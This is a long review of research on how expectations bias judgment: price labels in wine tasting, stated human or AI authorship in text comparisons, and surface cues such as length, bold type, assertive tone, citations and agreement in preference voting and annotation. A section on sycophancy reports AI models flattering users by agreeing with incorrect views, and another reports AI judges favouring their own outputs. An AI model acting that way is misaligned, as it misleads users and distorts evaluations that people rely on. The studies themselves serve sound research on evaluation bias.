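In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2011) varied the price and when tasters learned it. Disclosing a high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Disclosing a low price did not lower them. They concluded that hosts can safely tell guests what a wine cost, since guests may like an expensive wine much more for knowing its price and will like a cheap one little less.

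*Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2019) reports almost the opposite result from a pilot study whose method resembles the collection of preference labels. Fifty-three people at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly economics students and professors, each compared two glasses of white wine and chose the one they liked better. Both bottles held the same wine, but one had its price tag and label visible and the other was in a brown paper bag. This design avoided lying about prices, which economists generally disapprove of, although tasters assumed that the wines were different.

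When the visible bottle had a $5 tag, only 26 per cent of 35 people preferred it. When it had a $50 tag, 59 per cent of 18 people did. If the tag had no effect, both figures should be about 50 per cent, so the $5 tag lowered preference by 24 points and the $50 tag raised it by 9. Goldstein compares this difference to prospect theory, in which losses affect people more than gains of the same size. The tasters usually spent about $15 on a bottle, so the $5 tag was a third of their usual price and the $50 tag was a little over three times that price.

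The sample is too small to establish that the cheap tag had the stronger effect. The gap between 24 and 9 points has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the 59 per cent could be due to chance. The amounts people said they would pay also suggest the opposite. They offered $4.78 more for the $50 wine when the bottle was visible than when it was hidden, but only $2.19 less for the $5 wine. People also saw the price tag and the bottle's label together, so a cheap-looking label may account for some of the cheap tag's apparent effect.

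Forcing a choice can make a small influence look large. Tasters had to choose between two identical wines, and the only reason to prefer either glass was the bottle they could see. Someone who tasted no difference could choose by price without feeling strongly about it. An annotator who must choose between two equally good answers is in a similar position.

| Study | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
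| Schmidt and colleagues, 30 people | 5.21, against 5.03 without a price | 4.19, against 5.03 without a price |
| Werner and colleagues, 140 people | 3.04, against 2.53 at the true low price | 2.36, against 2.60 at the true high price |
| Almenberg and Dreber | Higher ratings, from women only | No lower ratings |
| Goldstein, 53 people | 59% chose the visible bottle | 26% chose the visible bottle |

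In Schmidt and colleagues' data, as in Goldstein's, a low price lowers ratings more than a high price raises them. But Schmidt's tasters gave their ratings without prices a week after the scans. If they rated all wine a little higher that day, the low price would seem to lower ratings more than it did, and the high price would seem to raise them less. The difference between the low-price and high-price ratings does not have this problem, because tasters gave both in the same session.

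In all four studies, any clear effect favoured the wine with the higher price, but the results differ on whether the high price raised ratings or the low price lowered them. The effect ranged from about a point in the scanner to less than half a point at the public tasting, though the scales may not be comparable. The difference between women and men is even less certain. Women reacted strongly to the low price in Goldstein's pilot, but it did not change women's ratings in Almenberg and Dreber's experiment. Only 19 women took part in the pilot, so Goldstein did not test the difference statistically.

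### Whether people prefer expensive wine when they cannot see the price

Tasters may be right to expect more from a $90 wine if expensive wines usually taste better. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) examined whether they do, using 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and neither they nor the people serving knew which wine was which. They rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12 per cent of the tasters had wine training, such as a sommelier course.

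The researchers fitted a straight line for each group:

rating = a + b × ln(price)

Because the formula uses the natural logarithm of price, ln, doubling the price has the same effect on the predicted rating at $5 as at $50. The coefficient b was −0.048 for ordinary tasters and about +0.09 for trained ones. A tenfold increase in price adds 2.3 to the logarithm, so it lowers an ordinary taster's predicted rating by 0.11 and raises a trained taster's by about 0.21. The scale from bad to great spans three points. If it spanned 100, the rating would fall by about 4 points for ordinary tasters and rise by about 7 for trained ones.

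The difference between the groups is better established than the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine. If price made no difference to trained tasters, chance would still produce a coefficient as far from zero as theirs about one time in ten. Goldstein and colleagues called the relationship positive in the working paper but only "non-negative" in the published version. The pattern was stronger when they left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines, so a few extreme bottles did not cause it. Price and training together explained only half of one per cent of the variation in ratings.

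Trained tasters may like expensive wines because those wines are better, or because training has taught them which flavours expensive wines tend to have. Blind ratings cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, price is somewhat helpful for predicting how much a trained taster will like a wine, but almost no help for an ordinary taster.

Two earlier experiments by Roman Weil, described by Goldstein and colleagues, suggest that many drinkers cannot detect the differences they pay for. Each taster tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses, two of which held the same wine. When the wines were a good and a bad vintage, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. When they were a producer's reserve and regular wines, 40 per cent succeeded. Those who found the odd glass were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the expensive one, which cost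 around ten times as much.

### Origin, colour and the expert's nose

A wine's region can set expectations, as its price can. In the first two studies of *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (Ashton, 2014), people tasted red wines from New Jersey and California knowing only their colour. Neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed one state's wines more than the other's. In the third study, Ashton told tasters that some of the wines were from New Jersey, but not which ones. They rated the wines they believed were from New Jersey as less enjoyable.

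Ashton let tasters form their own beliefs about where each wine came from, so those beliefs may have influenced the ratings, or the reverse. Someone who thinks little of New Jersey may enjoy a wine less after deciding that it comes from there, or may dislike a wine and therefore guess New Jersey. A researcher could separate these effects only by assigning the place names at random, as Werner and colleagues did with prices. Bodington incorrectly describes Ashton's study as an experiment in which judges heard a false origin for each wine, which would be stronger evidence.

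A wine's colour can create expectations just as a source label can, although colour is part of the wine and hiding the bottle does not hide it. In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) dyed a white Bordeaux red with grape pigment. Their tasters were 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, each student compared the undyed white with a real red, listed the smells and noted which wine had more of each. A week later, the students used their own lists to compare the white with the dyed version, again noting which wine had more of each smell.

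The students mostly assigned the dyed white the words they had used for the red wine, such as raspberry and blackcurrant. They described the wines without scoring them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colour made them like the wine more. They also had some ability to smell the difference between red and white. Morrot and colleagues estimate from other trials that people who smell a wine without seeing it can name its colour about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

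The task also encouraged the result, because a student who smelled no blackcurrant in either white wine still had to say which had more of it, and the red-looking glass was the obvious guess. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (2022) criticises this forced choice and has tasters rate the wines instead. A study of rosé avoids part of the problem by asking about similarity. According to International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news*, experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a real rosé than like the undyed white, and associated it with red fruit.

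The dye in the Bordeaux experiment may have been slightly detectable. Morrot and colleagues asked 50 other people to pick the odd glass out of sets of dyed and undyed wine, using opaque glasses and red light to hide the colour. They chose correctly in 120 of 300 attempts, when guessing would average 100. The researchers judged the difference not significant, but guessing would do that well only about one per cent of the time. Still, the score is what we would expect if people noticed the dye in one attempt in ten and guessed in the rest, which is far too rare to explain why the descriptions changed.

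It is less clear whether expertise protects judges from the influence of a price tag than whether it helps them in a blind tasting. The Economist reports that Rangel's team got similar results from members of Stanford University's wine club. Baba Shiv, another of the researchers, predicted in a 2008 Stanford press release that wine enthusiasts would react more strongly than other people because they care more. None of these price experiments tested competition judges, so they don't show how many points a State Fair judge would add for a $90 tag.

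### Whether expectation is part of enjoyment

Shiv argued that a price "can actually affect real quality". On this view, a drinker who enjoys a wine more because it seems expensive is not mistaken, since the extra enjoyment is real.

A beer experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe gives this view some support. One group learned before drinking that their beer contained vinegar, and another learned it after drinking but before rating. The first group gave significantly lower ratings. If the news had changed only what people thought they ought to say, it should have lowered both groups' ratings equally. Learning about the vinegar first apparently made the beer taste worse.

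Rangel also argues that relying on price makes sense when taste is unreliable. A standard statistical rule shows how much weight price might deserve. If repeat ratings correlate at r, the best estimate of a wine's quality gives a weight of r to the taste and 1 − r to what the taster already had reason to expect. The average r for experienced judges is 0.50, so they should weight taste and price equally if price predicts quality. According to Caltech, Rangel says most people are right to believe it does. But in the blind tastings, ordinary tasters enjoyed more expensive wines slightly less, so a high price gave them no reason to expect more pleasure.

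The rule also works badly for a panel, even if the price is informative. If seven judges each give half the weight to the price, their average does too. But seven separate tastings should get much more weight than one, about seven-eighths if the judges share the same taste. An organiser who wants to take the price into account can do so once, after averaging the blind scores.

A rating given with the price visible may predict better than a blind one how much someone will like the wine when they know what it cost, as a restaurant guest does. But it applies only to the wine at that price. Visitors in Werner and colleagues' study liked the cheap wine more when they thought it cost 40 francs, and a shopper who pays 10 francs for it will not expect a 40-franc wine. When the visitors saw the true prices, their average ratings for the three wines were 2.53, 2.66 and 2.60, differences that could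 be due to chance.

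## What a stated author does to judgments of text

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether an author's name affects judgments the way a price tag does. They had 556 people choose between passages by a human writer and passages by an AI model.

### Choosing between two passages

The human passages came from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each of the same 30 styles. Each participant compared five pairs and chose the passage that better captured the stated style. A third of the participants saw the passages labeled only A and B. Another third saw the true sources, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written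 by GPT-4". The rest saw those source labels swapped.

Participants chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3 per cent of the time when no author was named, 47.8 per cent when the true author was named and 61.5 per cent when it was attributed to Queneau. All three groups read the same passages, so the names alone caused the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures. The margin of error is about 4.5 points if the choices are treated as independent, and somewhat larger in reality because each person made five.

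This study is the closest text counterpart to a false price tag, because participants picked one of two texts, as annotators do. The names had a moderate effect. If two passages were equally good, the one with the human name would win about 57 per cent of the time (50 plus half of 13.7). The equivalent figure for wine prices, calculated from Schmidt and colleagues' ratings, was 66 per cent.

The three percentages fit a simple account in which people pick whichever passage has the human name in 13.7 per cent of choices and ignore the names in the rest. The GPT-4 passage won 55.3 per cent of choices without names, so on this account it should win 47.7 per cent with true names and 61.4 per cent with swapped names, almost exactly as observed. A slight bias in every choice would fit nearly as well, so the figures can't show whether the names decided a few choices or influenced all of them. Participants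 also took about 116 seconds to decide without names and about 90 seconds with them, which suggests that some used the names as a shortcut.

There is no sign that Queneau's name made people overlook an obvious failure. One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator kept to the rule, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose the GPT-4 version when they knew its source, and six of 33 chose it when it carried Queneau's name. With so few people per style, the drop could be due to chance.

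Part of the apparent effect of human authorship may have come from the literary prestige of Queneau's name. More than two-thirds of the participants had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had did not remove the effect. But a named author with a named translator still sounds like published literature, and "written" sounds better than "generated". Haverals and Martin found a similar shift with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested these only on AI judges.

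An earlier experiment, reported in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), tested the plain labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" on people. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose between a human text and an AI text. They compared encyclopedia paragraphs for readability, news summaries for relevance and clarity, and persuasive paragraphs for how well they supported an argument. The table shows how often people chose the AI text in both experiments.

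| Task | No names | True names | Swapped names | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Rephrased paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

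The effect doesn't depend on a famous author, since it was more than twice as large without one. The texts may explain part of the difference in size. A paragraph and its rephrased version have the same content, so a reader has little besides the source label to base a choice on. Queneau's science-fiction passage and GPT-4's version differ in content. The first has a Martian and invented alien words, while the second moves the bus ride to a space station.

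Zhu and colleagues' figures may also partly reflect carelessness. Workers earned 60 cents for reading a full news article and two summaries, and typically finished in about four minutes. Anyone in a hurry could choose by the source label and skip the reading. The researchers replaced only answers that took less than 20 seconds. Annotators who work quickly for low pay could take the same shortcut if their screens named the author of each text.

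### Rating one text at a time

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of a stated author on readers' ratings. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The page credited the story to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how creative and original the story was, how much they enjoyed it, and whether they would recommend it.

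The average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. Chance could easily produce these differences, but the 254 people in the analysis were too few to rule out a modest effect, because each rated only one story. The 0.20-point gap between the human name and Claude's has a margin of error of about 0.44, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.64.

An effect as large as Haverals and Martin's would fit inside that range. Ratings in the fiction study had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that spread stands for the error in each judgment, a text that wins 57 per cent of comparisons against another of equal quality has an advantage of about 0.35 points. A study the size of the fiction study would detect that gap only about a third of the time. The two experiments are therefore compatible, even though only one found a clear effect.

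The participants clearly noticed the names, because they guessed that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on the story and Claude six (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme guesses). Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 people who could not name the stated author afterwards, so a name might matter even less to ordinary readers, some of whom would not notice it.

The small average also hides opposite reactions. People with a favourable view of AI were much more willing to recommend the story credited to Claude than people with an unfavourable view. These reactions largely cancel out across many readers, but in a preference dataset with one annotator per pair, each would remain as an error in one direction or the other.

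Famous names had a clearer effect on ratings of poetry. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people rated ten poems. Five were by poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT in the style of other poets. One group was told that each poem was by a named poet, and another that each was by "an AI program". Among the 466 people in these two groups, the poets' names raised quality ratings by 0.81 points out of 7 (margin of error about 0.18).

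An effect of 0.81 points is outside the range consistent with the fiction study's results, so the small sample cannot fully explain why the results differ. The format cannot either, because people also rated the poems one at a time. The poets' fame is a likely cause, since J. Taylor is not a famous author. The AI credits also differed, and "an AI program" sounds less capable than "an AI system specialized in creative writing", the fiction study's description of Claude. Readers may also care more about who wrote a poem than about who wrote a cheerful summer story. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

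A stated author can also affect how people judge reasoning. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant was told that all the comments came from one kind of author.

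| Stated author | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

Readers gave sound comments similar ratings, about 3.84 on average, whoever the stated author was. They therefore rated good arguments about 1.3 points higher than bad ones when they believed an AI had written them, but only half a point higher when they believed a human had. Labelling comments as AI-written did not lower their ratings compared with giving no source, so the difference came from leniency towards humans. The groups that gave the two lenient ratings also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which again suggests a shortcut. This leniency may not extend to errors that readers can spot at a glance, as in the lipogram.

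AI authorship is not always a disadvantage. Yang, Allen and colleagues found that managers at a consulting firm rated content more highly when they knew its author had used GPT. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), a study of 118 students answering multiple-choice questions, found no significant difference in the weight they gave to advice from an "AI chatbot" and from a human "expert". The direction of the effect probably depends on what people expect AI to do well. A manager may see AI use as a sign of efficiency, while a reader of poetry may see it as a sign that nobody meant the words.

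### Model and company names

All these experiments compare a stated human author with a stated AI author, but an annotator usually chooses between two AI answers. A more relevant test would show people identical chatbot answers under the names of different real models, such as Claude and Gemini. There appear to be no published experiments like this with human judges, and only a few come close.

The closest recent study is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In it, 403 American adults each debated a topic for three rounds with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. Half read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese company. Both groups actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

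The participants changed their opinions substantially, and about equally with both chatbots. Before the conversation, they had less trust in the Chinese chatbot's character and intentions, but no less in its competence. A maker's nationality can therefore affect what people think of a chatbot without affecting how much it persuades them. But these participants never chose between two answers, and neither chatbot's name had a reputation. Someone who admires one company's chatbot and dislikes another's might react more strongly.

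In an older study using well-known brands, *Brand awareness and the evaluation of search results*, Jansen, Zhang and Zhang (2007) showed 32 people search results under four search-engine brands, controlling for the quality of the results. Average relevance ratings differed by 25 per cent between the highest-rated brand and the lowest. With only 32 people, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the highest and lowest of four averages will always differ somewhat by chance.

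In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, knowing which model had written each one. The researchers showed the names deliberately, to reflect how students really choose between AI tools, including their trust in familiar brands. That is a sensible aim for a study of students' habits, but because every student saw the true names, the results cannot separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of its brand.

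### Whether annotators see names

Zhu and colleagues warn that a bias towards human authorship could reach AI models through RLHF. Source labels could cause this only if annotators saw them and they differed between the two answers. That is unlikely under the standard procedure, because the same model writes both answers.

Knowing that an AI wrote both answers might still affect their absolute ratings, but if it lowers both equally, the preference stays the same. This knowledge might also help raters, because in the experiment with flawed arguments, people who believed an AI had written the comments were better at telling sound reasoning from unsound than people who believed a human had.

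When annotators compare answers from different models, seeing the models' names could influence their choice. The memory study and the evaluation for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* both hid the names, which suggests that blind comparison is a familiar practice. But outsiders rarely see commercial annotators' screens, so they cannot tell how widespread it is.

On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, reports that the operators filter out conversations containing the names of models or companies, such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic.

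The Arena has to discard votes in which a model reveals its identity, because a user can ask a chatbot who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) did this while collecting data from the site and identified 64 models that ten companies were testing privately. It relied on the discard rule to keep its own votes from affecting the rankings. Anonymity on the site is easy to break this way, but the resulting votes should not count.

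If a site shows the models' names only after the vote, the names cannot change that vote. Regular users may still learn from them to recognise a model by its style the next time, and a keyword filter would not catch that.

People can also guess who wrote a text when the name is hidden. In the poetry experiment, 230 people weren't told who wrote the poems, and after rating each one they guessed whether a human had written it. Only 47 per cent of their guesses were right, but they had rated the poems they attributed to humans 0.89 points higher than the others, about the same difference as the stated names produced. As with Ashton's New Jersey wines, the belief may have influenced the rating, or the reverse. Annotators who know that both answers come from AI don't have to guess whether a human wrote them, but they may still guess which company's model did.

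If names did sway annotators, the reward model would learn the bias indirectly, because it receives the text of each answer but not the author's name. For example, if annotators favoured answers with Claude's name on them, the reward model would give higher scores to features that distinguish Claude's answers, such as typical phrases or a certain layout, whichever model wrote them. The finished dataset would not show that a name had caused the preference.

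### AI models as judges

Stated authorship also sways AI judges, so replacing human annotators with them does not remove the bias. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, 13 AI models chose the GPT-4 passage 49.4 per cent of the time without names, 29.8 per cent with true names and 64.1 per cent with swapped names. The shift of 34.3 points is two and a half times the human one, and all 13 models reacted more strongly than people did. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three AI models picked the best of several blog posts. Claude chose its own posts 60 per cent of the time when they carried its name and 18 per cent when they carried Gemini's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten newer models rated sets of story ideas from 1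 to 7. They scored the same sets 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model". But the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated arguments much the same whoever the stated author was. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own slightly less when they could see the names. Most of their self-preference was present without names, so hiding the names would not remove it.

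## Length, formatting and tone in blind comparisons

An annotator comparing two answers without knowing who wrote them can still see at a glance that one is long, neatly arranged, confident or full of references, just as a taster can still see a wine's colour when the label is hidden. These features suggest effort and authority, and an annotator can go by them instead of checking whether the answer is right, which takes time and sometimes expertise. A feature of this kind is a *surface cue* if it sways judges without making the answer better. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the operators of a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some visitors may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

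### Length, lists and bold type

Preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, but the difference varies a lot. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), they are 4 per cent longer for multilingual requests and 19 per cent longer for programming. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2 per cent. These averages don't show whether people like length itself or the extra content that comes with it.

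In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and judgment. In 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time. The better answers also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which one was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66 per cent of the better answers' advantage over an even split.

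If that share applies to all the comparisons, length explains about 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50 per cent. A better answer would beat an equally long rival about 56 per cent of the time, but a longer rival only about 45 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Lengthening a weaker answer may also have improved it by making room for more legal points, and the researchers caution against treating the whole effect as bias.

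The evidence on formatting is observational. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from the French site. They controlled for which models were competing, since a strong model may happen to use a lot of bold type. In an otherwise even match, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival would win about 54 per cent of votes. The figure was about 52 per cent for headings and for lists, and 51 per cent for emoji. Code blocks made no detectable difference overall.

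These features usually occur together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. When Zilinskas and colleagues also allowed for length and vocabulary, the figure for bold type fell from about 55 to 53 per cent on the same set of votes. Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations, where the figure was 52 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when people voted after one exchange. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

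### Confident wording and citations

The clearest evidence that a surface cue can hide errors comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, including product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

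| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They found errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

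The researchers' percentages are rough because the sample of 300 was spread over five styles. That gives about 60 answers per style and a margin of error of around 10 points, so assertive answers may contain no more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large for sampling error to explain. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems.

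Assertive answers also received higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 between the assertiveness and quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confidence made answers seem better or good answers sounded more confident.

Citations can make an answer look well researched even if nobody opens the links. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public site compared answers from chatbots that search the web and cast about 12,000 votes. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry formula. A standard increase in supporting citations was associated with a score 0.29 higher on the formula's scale, and the same increase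 in irrelevant citations with a score 0.27 higher. Either difference corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of otherwise even matches. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Their 800 conversations are too few to establish this. Each of the two figures has a margin of error of at least 0.14, so users might value a supporting citation noticeably more than an irrelevant one. The "irrelevant" category also includes citations to pages on a related subject and citations for claims that go slightly beyond their source, which a reader could accept even after opening the link. Still, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes, and it is hard to see what they added to the answers.

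### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please by agreeing with the person who asked. AI researchers call this *sycophancy* when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People also sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

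However, agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded both whether the user's claim was valid and whether the answer agreed with it. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92 per cent of the 299 examples checked. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

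| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable answers is small. Counting each tie as half a win, the more agreeable answer won about 55 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 54 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 51 per cent in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because people often favour agreement most where it is appropriate.

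That argument fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for moral claims the grader considered invalid. Some rows may contain little more than 100 comparisons. With that few, the +23.4 gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points and still be well above zero. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so they may have more reason than paid annotators to welcome agreement.

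### How style control works

Organisers of public rankings try to correct for surface cues with a method called *style control*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it on that site in August 2024. They started from the Bradley–Terry formula, with r standing for the score of a whole model rather than a single answer, and added a term for each feature of style:

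P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each g is the weight of that feature, which the computer estimates from the votes together with the models' scores. For length, the difference is

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-word gap counts as only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 words, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 words. The site then ranks the models by r alone, in effect comparing them as if both answers had the same length and formatting.

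Suppose voters compare models X and Y 1,000 times. In 800 of the comparisons, X's answer is twice as long as Y's, and X wins 65 per cent of the votes. In the other 200, the answers are equally long, and X wins 55 per cent. X therefore wins 630 votes in all, or 63 per cent, which the standard formula converts to a score gap of ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53.

With length in the formula, the 200 meetings between answers of equal length determine the gap between the models, because d is 0 and the length term disappears. The gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the other 800 meetings, the total is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, so the length term is the remaining 0.42. Since d is one-third when one answer is twice as long as the other, the weight g is about 1.25. Including length therefore reduces X's lead from 0.53 to 0.20. On the scale these sites usually publish, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten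 to one, the lead falls from 92 points to 35.

Length seems to influence votes more for some requests than for others. In *Search Arena*, it had less than half as much influence when people wanted a single fact as it had overall. A real site doesn't account for this difference, because it estimates one weight for each feature from all its votes.

Correcting for style can change a ranking considerably. Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style feature on Chatbot Arena. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The site's operators later added emoji and emotional tone to the formula (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). On the French site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Zilinskas and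 colleagues also controlled for vocabulary and sentence structure in their own analysis, and found that 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

### Whether the correction removes bias or quality

An answer may be longer because it is better. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which adds both words and substance. A good legal answer may need extra length to cover exceptions, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. If strong models write fuller and clearer answers, style control underrates them.

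Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing the French rankings with ability tests that do not use votes. If the correction removed only bias, the corrected ranking should match those tests more closely. On the broadest measure, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. Chance could explain these differences, and the comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which had moved furthest on the live site. The tests also measure skills such as science and programming, while people may vote for a chatbot because it explains things well. The comparison gives no evidence that the correction improves the ranking, but it does not prove that the raw ranking is better.

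People also seem to want answers that are long enough, rather than as long as possible. On the French site, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45 per cent among shorter answers but by only 6 per cent among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues' annotators likewise preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. This pattern fits readers who care about completeness better than readers who treat length purely as a sign of effort, who would have less reason to stop favouring longer answers.

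*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two training methods that made reward models rely less on length also made them less accurate. The models' failure rate more than doubled on requests for which annotators favoured the longer answer. However, accuracy here means agreement with annotators. If annotators have a bias towards length, a reward model without that bias will disagree with them more often, so a loss of accuracy does not show that the method removed anything valuable.

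Whether a cue's effect is a bias probably depends on the cue. Assertive wording concealed errors that a careful check could find, so its effect is a bias. The case that irrelevant citations also bias raters is nearly as strong. Researchers could settle the question for bold type by showing people the same words with and without it, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Length is harder to test because making an answer much longer changes what it says. Until there is better evidence, their suggestion to publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side is sensible, since readers could at least see from a large gap that a model's position depends on its style.

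### Why more annotators do not help

Annotators share much of whatever bias is in these effects. Some prefer short answers, but if more prefer long ones, adding annotators makes the longer answer more likely to win.

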